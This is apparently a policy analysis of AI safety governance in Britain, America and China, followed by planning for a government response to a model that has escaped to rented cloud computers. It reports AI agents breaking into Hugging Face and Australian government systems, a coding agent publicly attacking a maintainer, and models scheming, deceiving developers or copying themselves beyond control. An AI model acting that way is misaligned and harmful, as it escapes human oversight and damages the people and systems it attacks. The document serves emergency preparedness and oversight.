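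Mandatory incident reporting looks like the most promising subject for a deal. Clayton is considering it, the charter reportedly includes a question about it, and the accord's signatories have accepted that their commitments could become law. The task force should report about six weeks after the new Congress meets. If it recommends a duty to report incidents, Democrats could pass one with Trump's support. But they might decide that investigating his dealings with AI companies would benefit them more than a joint bill, and he might veto a sensible bill to deny them a success.

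### What they fund

The American counterpart of Britain's AISI is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press. That implies Britain spends about $80 million a year on AISI, or around $1.16 per person, compared with 3 cents per person in the United States.

The comparison exaggerates the gap in overall effort. The National Security Agency has its own AI security centre, and much of the relevant American research happens in companies and universities. But $10 million is very little for a country with most of the leading developers. Shulman and Thornley's proposal allowed up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance over ten years, and at its present funding rate the American centre would receive 1% of that over the same period.

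Burnham's government has also announced £500 million in its latest Budget, on top of £200 million from an earlier spending review. The money covers tests of advanced models, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. Most of this would be worth having even if no AI system ever escaped human control, so the £700 million cannot be treated as Britain's budget against misalignment. The announcement also does not include a breakdown of the total.

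China appears to publish no comparable figure. It spends heavily on AI, and some of that money must go toward making models reliable, but outsiders can't tell how much funds research on systems that resist correction.

### What they want from other countries

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. Burnham wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at the leaders' summit that November. He has proposed four "guardrails":

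- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and kept away from "bad actors".

Quick reporting and independent checks are more useful demands than AI that does what people want, because a government can require them and others can see whether it has. Researchers do not yet know how to guarantee that AI will do what people want, so no government can order it. AISI was due to publish draft standards before a G20 meeting in Miami. These will matter more than the slogans if they specify details such as how many hours a company has to report an escaped agent.

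Timing is also a problem. If the cyber tasks that AI can complete alone keep doubling in length every five months, they will be about five times as long by the time the leaders sign anything. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the summit.

G20 leaders work by consensus, so a declaration would need American consent, and the White House has reportedly told members to keep their "hands off" new global rules. G20 declarations are also not legally binding. Darren Jones, the former Cabinet Office minister, wants a treaty on the safe development of superintelligence, which would bind the countries that joined but would be even harder to agree on.

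China says it wants global rules and has offered to host the institution that would make them. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and his government published a plan that included both safety work and help for poorer countries to develop AI. The proposal would also increase Chinese influence over the rules, but its safety provisions may still be sincere.

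All three governments have endorsed human control of AI in some form. Burnham calls it a core principle, China's 2023 initiative included it, and Trump's memorandum requires it for the systems his security agencies use. The three governments could probably agree on a sentence about human control at the G20, but they would find it much harder to agree on who may inspect a laboratory in California or Hangzhou.

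The United States and China, the two largest AI powers, have held talks on AI on and off since 2024. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but announced no agreement. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After Trump met Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". A headline on the Czech site iDNES.cz (2026) summed up the meeting as agreement on the need for safety measures. According to the site's report on the December talks in Washington, however, Trump doesn't share the fear of losing control of AI and insists that nobody can slow it down.

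The two sides announced a means of communication, with a further exchange due by November. They did not limit what either may build, but the channel could still be valuable. If an American company's test agents broke into a Chinese bank, Chinese officials would have good reason to suspect an American intelligence agency and might retaliate within hours. A call explaining what had happened could prevent that, if the Americans already knew whose agents they were and the Chinese believed the explanation. OpenAI needed days to trace its own agents in July, so the channel would work much better with fast domestic incident reporting.

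### What the comparison can show about leadership

Three countries are too few to establish that Britain has a leader who takes the danger seriously, that America has one who does not, and that this explains the difference in their policies. Besides their leaders, America, Britain and China differ in their AI industries, their political institutions and how AI has already affected them. With three cases and four possible explanations, several combinations of these would fit the facts equally well.

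The location of the AI industry may explain much of the difference between Burnham and Trump. All six companies that signed the accord are American. A slowdown would reduce American investment and perhaps American power, while Britain, whose best-known laboratory belongs to Google, would give up much less. A British prime minister can more easily ask for restraint when most of it would happen in California.

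Exposure matters too, as three very different leaders reacted after AI had reached their own governments' systems. Burnham spoke a week after the attack on his pensions department, and the American task force demanded immediate reporting after a model had used a State Department website. Australia went further. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to data from Services Australia, the government's benefits agency, and three other systems. OpenAI learned of this in August but told the government only in mid-September, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, thought the effect on privacy was minor. But his government accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review, including one to consider mandatory reporting, and he promised a new AI safety regulator.

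Leaders may also be responding to voters. A YouGov poll in September found that one in three Britons named AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction, up from 15% a year earlier. People can give that answer while thinking extinction very unlikely, but politicians will notice that worry about AI has doubled.

Comparing the same country under different leaders is more informative. On the day Trump revoked Biden's order, America had the same companies, Constitution and experience of AI as the day before, so the change was due to him. Britain is a weaker example. Burnham moved AI policy into his own office, while another Labour prime minister had left it with a separate department. He did so on 20 July, the day OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents, so he was not responding to that discovery. But he may have been thinking of economic growth rather than catastrophe.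 Labour has still not introduced the law it promised in 2024, although it has the majority to pass one. British institutions are not preventing it, so the most likely explanation is that successive prime ministers had higher priorities.

Incidents can evidently lead a president who does not believe in the worst case to change course, at least on monitoring and reporting. In January 2025 Trump abolished a requirement to share safety tests, and by October 2026 his officials were considering a legal duty to report incidents. His opinion of the doomsayers had hardly changed in between, but AI agents had broken into companies and used a government website.

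All this evidence concerns what governments do and doesn't measure how safe anyone is. Britain's larger institute may find dangerous faults that Americans miss, or Anthropic may decline to send it the model that has those faults. A president who is sceptical of the risk but forces companies to report every escaped agent could reduce it more than a worried prime minister whose compact has no effect.

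In *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption* (December 2026), the Institute for Government, a British think tank, describes Burnham's task as preparation. His new committee could start by finding out whether anyone in his government can get an AI company to stop a system on a Sunday night.

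## Planning a government response to loss of control

Officials can prepare for AI emergencies by planning in detail for the most likely one, or by building capabilities that would help in many of them. Fire brigades mostly take the second approach. They keep ladders, hoses and breathing equipment, which are useful at almost any fire, and don't write a separate plan for every house.

Suppose officials can imagine five AI emergencies that would do equal harm, and the most likely one accounts for 30% of the expected harm. A detailed plan that prevents all the harm from that emergency, and none from the others, would prevent 30% of the expected harm. A team that could halve the harm from any of the five would prevent 50%. The detailed plan is better only if the most likely emergency accounts for more than half of the expected harm, and nobody can confidently name an AI emergency that does.

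Leaders are also bad at guessing which crisis they will face. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) recall that George W. Bush planned to reduce America's commitments abroad before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that Joe Biden wanted "stable and predictable" relations with Moscow before Russia invaded Ukraine.

### A model on rented computers

Mengesha and colleagues suggest a test that doesn't require estimating probabilities. Officials imagine that an unreleased model has copied itself to rented cloud computers. They then ask who would detect it, which agency would take charge, whom that agency should consult and what legal powers it would need. Suppose, for example, that the developer is American and that the model escapes on a Friday evening and uses stolen card details to rent machines in Virginia and the Netherlands.

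The developer has the best chance of being the first to notice that a copy of its model has left its network. A working copy must include the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so engineers might see an enormous file leaving. The cloud company hosting the copy would see only a new customer using a lot of computing power. A victim would see an attack but might not recognise the attacker, just as Hugging Face did not recognise its attacker in July. The American government might already have tested the model under its voluntary early-access scheme, which would help officials recognise the model but not detect that a copy was running elsewhere.

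In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) describe a problem they call "detection asymmetry". Developers see most hazards early but have the least incentive to report them, while the people who could judge the harm can't see what caused it. Gomez and colleagues consider this a good argument for mandatory reporting.

Existing reporting duties might not require the developer to notify anyone that weekend. California's law has applied since January 2026 and the EU's duty to report serious incidents since August, according to Mengesha and colleagues. But Gomez and colleagues point out that both mostly require a report only after someone has been harmed. In California, the escape of a model's weights is reportable only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. One clause, covering a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, doesn't require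 confirmed harm. The developer would therefore probably have to report the escape if the model tricked the monitoring software, but might not if it left through a badly configured connection.

A slow report could be almost useless. If the number of copies of a model doubled every day, one copy on Friday would become 8 by Monday and 32,768 after 15 days, the time California gives developers to report most incidents. The model would probably run out of stolen payment cards or available chips well before then, but a response during the first weekend would still be far more useful than one during the second.

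Once the developer has called, somebody must take charge. In Washington, the FBI could treat the escape as a computer crime and the Department of Homeland Security as a threat to infrastructure, while the Super Intelligence Force has mainly been asked for recommendations. FBI agents would want to preserve the rented machines as evidence, but engineers at Homeland Security might want to wipe them immediately. In London, Patrick Vallance's taskforce, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Cabinet Office could all have a claim to lead the response.

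The Centre for Long-Term Resilience called for stronger reporting of AI incidents in 2024 because it feared that Britain's science department did not know about many of them, according to UKAuthority's *Thinktank advocates reporting system for AI incidents*. The centre's September 2025 report, which Whittaker summarises, examined how prepared the country was for AI security incidents and warned that the risk of major ones, such as disruption to critical infrastructure, was still growing.

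Naming a lead agency before a crisis takes little effort. Mengesha and colleagues also recommend checking in advance which contacts the government has at AI laboratories, cloud companies and foreign regulators. They cite a March 2026 Chatham House report on the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19. In all three cases, officials built such networks during the crisis instead of before it. Looking for a cloud company's emergency number after a crisis has begun can delay the response by hours.

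The lead agency would need at least four legal powers:

- to obtain the cloud company's customer records;
- to order the company to suspend the account;
- to make the developer explain how to recognise the model;
- to make other cloud companies search for copies.

In the easiest version of the scenario, the agency needs none of these powers, because the cloud company closes any account that uses stolen cards. They matter if the company refuses, or if the model has taken over a hospital's account, because closing it would also stop the hospital's work.

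Finding every copy of the model is harder than closing one account. If investigators have an independent 90% chance of finding each of ten copies, they have only a 35% chance of finding them all, and a copy they miss can rent more machines. They might therefore wait until they can shut down every copy at once, but waiting gives the model more time to spread.

The AI Kill Switch Act would not help much here. It would require developers to keep the ability "to throttle, suspend, or shut" down their most powerful systems, in the words of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). But according to Broadband Breakfast, it covers only systems that a company offers to others, so it would not apply to an unreleased model. A developer's switch also can't shut down a copy running on someone else's computers. The bill would fine companies up to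 $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, and that would make most of them obey. In this scenario, though, the developer may be desperate to help but unable to.

Among other American bills, the Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal standards agency write guidance on controlling AI agents, and in September the Senate blocked an attempt to rush through an AI Emergency Button Act, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. Politicians also disagree about who should control the switch. Senator John Kennedy would leave it with the companies that own the models, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026). That could work while a model is on its owner's machines, but in the case discussed here the cloud company also has to act. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that lawmakers have not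 made clear who would use a switch, what it would turn off or when using it would be justified.

American officials have no authority over the machines in the Netherlands, so they would have to call the Dutch government. They should also call any country whose systems the model is attacking, and use the new incident channel to Beijing if Chinese officials might mistake the model for an American weapon.

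Gomez and colleagues designed eight criteria for deciding when an incident warrants such a call. Most depend on factors such as severity and spread, but an incident qualifies immediately if a model's weights have escaped or its developer has lost control of it, even if nobody has been hurt. They borrowed this idea from the World Health Organization, whose members must report even a single case of smallpox.

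They tried the criteria on ten real or alleged incidents. Five warranted international coordination, two warranted an alert and three warranted no international response. One of the two alert cases involved an AI coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. Nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model behind it, so officials would not have known whom to contact.

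The criteria have a weakness in scenarios like this one, because officials must first judge whether AI helped cause the incident. Gomez and colleagues excluded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. A Dutch bank that the escaped model attacked might not know for days that AI was responsible. The criteria let officials record how confident they are about the cause, but this would help only if they kept investigating incidents whose cause they had marked "unknown".

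### Testing capabilities against many scenarios

Officials can learn what they lack from a single scenario, but they may then prepare only for that one. Mengesha and colleagues therefore adapted capability-based planning, a method from defence and homeland security that tests a list of capabilities against many scenarios. They published a small pilot in August 2026.

The library contains 28 scenarios covering four kinds of emergency: loss of control, dangerous concentrations of power, AI emergencies involving biology, and AI emergencies involving cyberattacks. Three features, each with two possible values, divide each kind into eight combinations, and one scenario was sought for each combination. For loss of control, the features are whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether recursive self-improvement has occurred. The scenarios were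 chosen for variety, not likelihood, and when several fitted one combination, the most severe was used.

A capability in this study is an action paired with a target, such as containing a model or containing the computers it runs on. For each scenario, raters asked whether a capability applied, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then scored its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3. A government can use these ratings with different rules, depending on what it cares about:

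| Decision rule | What the government looks for in a capability |
|---|---|
| No-regret | It helps at least partly and has no severe side effects |
| Strict effectiveness | It changes the course of the crisis and has no severe side effects |
| Misuse-averse | It helps at least partly, and using it costs only money and effort |
| Minimax | It helps at least partly and has no realistic substitute |
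| Existential-tail insurance | It helps at least partly and has no realistic substitute in an existential catastrophe |

The rule they call minimax picks out the capabilities whose absence would ruin the response. Unlike minimax regret, it doesn't calculate losses or regrets.

Getting institutions to act together and organising joint action with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. The main exception was strict effectiveness, under which getting institutions to act together qualified in only about one of the 28 scenarios (4%), while containing a deployed system qualified in nine (32%). This is plausible, since coordination helps in nearly every crisis but is seldom what resolves it.

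Some loss-of-control scenarios simultaneously required 12 of the 13 capabilities that the team rated. These scenarios also depended most on preparation. The gap between what a scenario needed and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control, compared with 36% for cyberattacks, where officials can use existing institutions.

The figure of 12 is the highest count for any scenario, not the average, and the definition of "necessary" makes high counts more likely. A capability counts as necessary if the response would fail without it or without something that depends on it. Containing a model depends on detecting it, so detection counts as necessary whenever containment does.

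The pilot was also very small. The team had identified 65 capabilities but rated only 13, with at most two people rating each. In a full study, each rater who covered the whole list would have to make 1,820 assessments (65 × 28), each with up to five parts. Team members did the rating themselves and describe many of their ratings as informed guesses, because no government has tried these things. If one rater had changed one answer, the result for mobilising institutions under strict effectiveness might have dropped to zero or doubled.

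The method still makes an implicit assumption about probabilities. Under most of its rules, a capability scores higher if it helps in more scenarios, so an improbable scenario counts as much as a probable one. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this and say that weighting the scenarios would require the forecasts they wanted to avoid. A minister who thinks a cyberattack is a hundred times more likely than loss of control should therefore look at the results for each kind of emergency separately.

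Other planners have studied fewer emergencies in more depth. Mengesha and colleagues say that the research organisation RAND's outline of a loss-of-control response plan, published in October 2025, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's work on incidents each cover only one class of threat. RAND has also rehearsed the decisions in an exercise called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, in which players acted as the senior committee of the National Security Council and had to recommend an American response. A government could use the broad method to decide what to build and exercises like RAND's to test whether it works.

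Britain's National Capabilities Assessment tested all 23 of the country's emergency response capabilities in 2026. Adding a scenario with an escaped AI model to the next assessment would show whether any of those capabilities includes the power to suspend a cloud account.

### Triggers agreed in advance

Officials who have the right powers can still waste days arguing about whether to use them. An if-then commitment settles this beforehand by specifying that if a model shows a particular dangerous ability, named people will take particular measures. This doesn't require anyone to predict when the ability will appear. The idea's early advocates had governments in mind, according to Mengesha and colleagues, but AI companies adopted it instead. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) argues that the companies' version, with tests before release and precautions planned in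 tiers, would also fit the preventive stages of China's emergency system.

Anthropic loosened its commitments in February 2026. According to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026), its revised policy has one column for what the company refuses to do even if others do it, and another for what it thinks the whole industry should avoid but won't give up alone. Competition is the obvious explanation. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that executives increasingly believe they can't safely slow the race on their own.

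Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, adds that precise triggers limit managers' freedom. If a trigger is set badly, false alarms make people stop trusting it, or a missed alarm lets harm build up. Everybody would benefit from one company's caution, but that company would bear the burden.

Companies have sometimes been more cautious in practice than their written policies required. OpenAI and Anthropic both said in 2026 that they had slowed development over safety concerns, then resumed after adding safeguards, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026). But the companies chose when to slow down and resume, so no government could have relied on these slowdowns in its planning.

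Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their if-then plans. It might reveal, for instance, that a cloud company expects a call from the developer before it suspends an account, while the developer expects the cloud company to notice the problem itself. Companies might also deposit a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act. The bond would have to be large. If a company would gain $1 billion by ignoring a trigger and has a 50% chance of getting caught, a bond below $2 billion would not deter it.

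A good trigger for a government response is something people can observe. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning signs, including scheming, in which a model secretly pursues misaligned goals while appearing aligned. Scheming is a serious warning, but a model that does it well will hide it. Engineers can check much more easily whether a model's weights have been copied outside the developer's systems.

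A narrow definition of loss of control can also delay action. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that the International AI Safety Report counts an incident as loss of control only if there is "no clear path to regaining control". An escaped model that could be switched off with one phone call would not qualify. Under the EU's code of practice for AI developers, it would qualify as soon as people could no longer reliably direct it. An emergency plan should use the broader definition, because officials need to act while regaining control is still easy.

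Small incidents may also deserve a response when they share a cause. Gomez and colleagues would assess such incidents together, as EU rules already require for computer failures at banks. Under such a rule, the visa applications that Anthropic's model submitted in May and August 2026 might have counted as one pattern, but only if somebody had noticed the first ones. A regulator could also require changes after each report. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that a government agency help revise the developer's security procedures, so that the next model can't escape in the same way.

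### Planning for the aftermath

Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have also privately rehearsed how the public and politicians might turn on them after a catastrophe, according to *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of an October Axios report. They think the most likely cause is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Their planning is mainly about educating members of Congress, because they want to shape the laws that leaders will turn to afterwards.

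Many industry insiders told Axios that they expected a major event within six to twelve months, or between April and October 2027. The deadline makes the prediction more useful, but the insiders are anonymous, and a criminal with an AI tool could cause such an event without anyone losing control of a model. OpenAI said it did not treat its scenarios as inevitable. Dario Amodei gave a related warning that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet, which the security executive Greg Notch called "far-fetched", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*.

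It is reasonable for companies to plan for this, and legislators need their technical knowledge. But if a government has no bill of its own when the disaster comes, it will probably start from one the companies helped write.

Governments can draft emergency laws in advance. British officials had prepared a draft bill for an influenza pandemic, which they used as a basis for the Coronavirus Act. Parliament passed the Act within a week in March 2020. The speed was valuable, but it left MPs very little time to question the sweeping powers the Act contained. Parliament could debate a draft AI bill now, including who can order a shutdown and how long the order lasts, and leave only the final vote for an emergency.

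In the United States, a draft would need support from both parties. Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate, according to Lau and colleagues, so they would still need four Republicans to pass most bills. A Democratic aide told Axios that the parties had cooperated during COVID-19 and the 2008 financial crisis. Doing so again would be easier if they had already agreed on the text.

### How a plan could fail

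Plans go out of date. According to Mengesha and colleagues, national planning scenarios that American officials wrote in the mid-2000s continued to shape their list of capabilities long after the threats had changed. AI changes much faster. The Star reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were each releasing models roughly every four to six weeks in 2026, so a plan revised once a year could be about nine to thirteen releases behind. The instructions for recognising a model may be useless within months, while a legal power to suspend a cloud account could last for decades. Officials could therefore review the technical parts after every major release and the legal parts much less often.

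A shutdown order may also achieve little against a model that anyone can download. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI runs on phones, laptops and data-centre networks, and that "you'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down". Michael Vermeer, who studies AI emergencies at RAND, concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against a rogue AI that has spread around the world. One option is to send another AI to hunt it, but he considers this speculative, and people could lose control of the second AI too.

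This objection is strongest for small models and for ones that have already spread. The most powerful models need racks of specialised chips, so they can't run on a phone, and officials have far fewer places to search. The escaped model's weights are also not yet public in the scenario. Once somebody posts them online, officials can't expect to remove every copy. This is why *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments help protect weights before they leak. Against models that are already public, a government has to rely more on repairing weak software, keeping backups and using AI to detect attacks.

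Planning can also give false comfort. A minister who hears that the country has a kill switch may allow riskier development, even though nobody has tried it on a model that resists. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* mentions a start-up that paused testing after a kill switch failed to stop a rogue agent. As with sandbox tests, a series of successful drills proves less than it seems to. A team that passes ten independent drills in a row could still have a true failure rate of about one in four. Drills are more useful when officials don't know the scenario in advance and have to report what went wrong.

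A catastrophe might also happen too quickly for anyone to respond. The Institute for Security and Technology doubts this. In its *Q&A* (2026), it expects loss of control to develop "Gradually, and then suddenly", which would leave time for warnings. Anthropic was more worried in October 2026. According to a Czech report, ČT24's *Lídři v oblasti AI čekají na „AIpokalypsu“. Obávají se hněvu veřejnosti*, it described AI systems that could copy themselves across the internet unstoppably and said this might be only months away. The two views are compatible, because a danger could build up for a year and then spread in an hour.

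Machines can react faster than ministers. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidental loss of control, like the rules that halt trading when share prices crash. But false alarms could trigger them too. A system that checks for danger every hour and is wrong once in a thousand checks will cause about nine needless shutdowns a year. A stock exchange can reopen within minutes, but a hospital may take much longer to recover, so automatic shutdowns make most sense where restarting is quick and cheap, such as in a laboratory's own tests.

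The same paper recommends that people with the necessary authority decide how to respond to an AI system that deliberately resists control. Its most extreme measures include shutting down power and production, and accepting catastrophic damage to prevent an existential outcome. No leader should have to consider that choice for the first time when the model is already spreading.

A response plan can be worthwhile even if most catastrophes would happen too fast for it to help. If 80% of them would leave no time to respond, and the plan would stop half of the others, it would lower the total risk by a tenth. Reducing the remaining risk would depend on what developers and governments had done before the model escaped.
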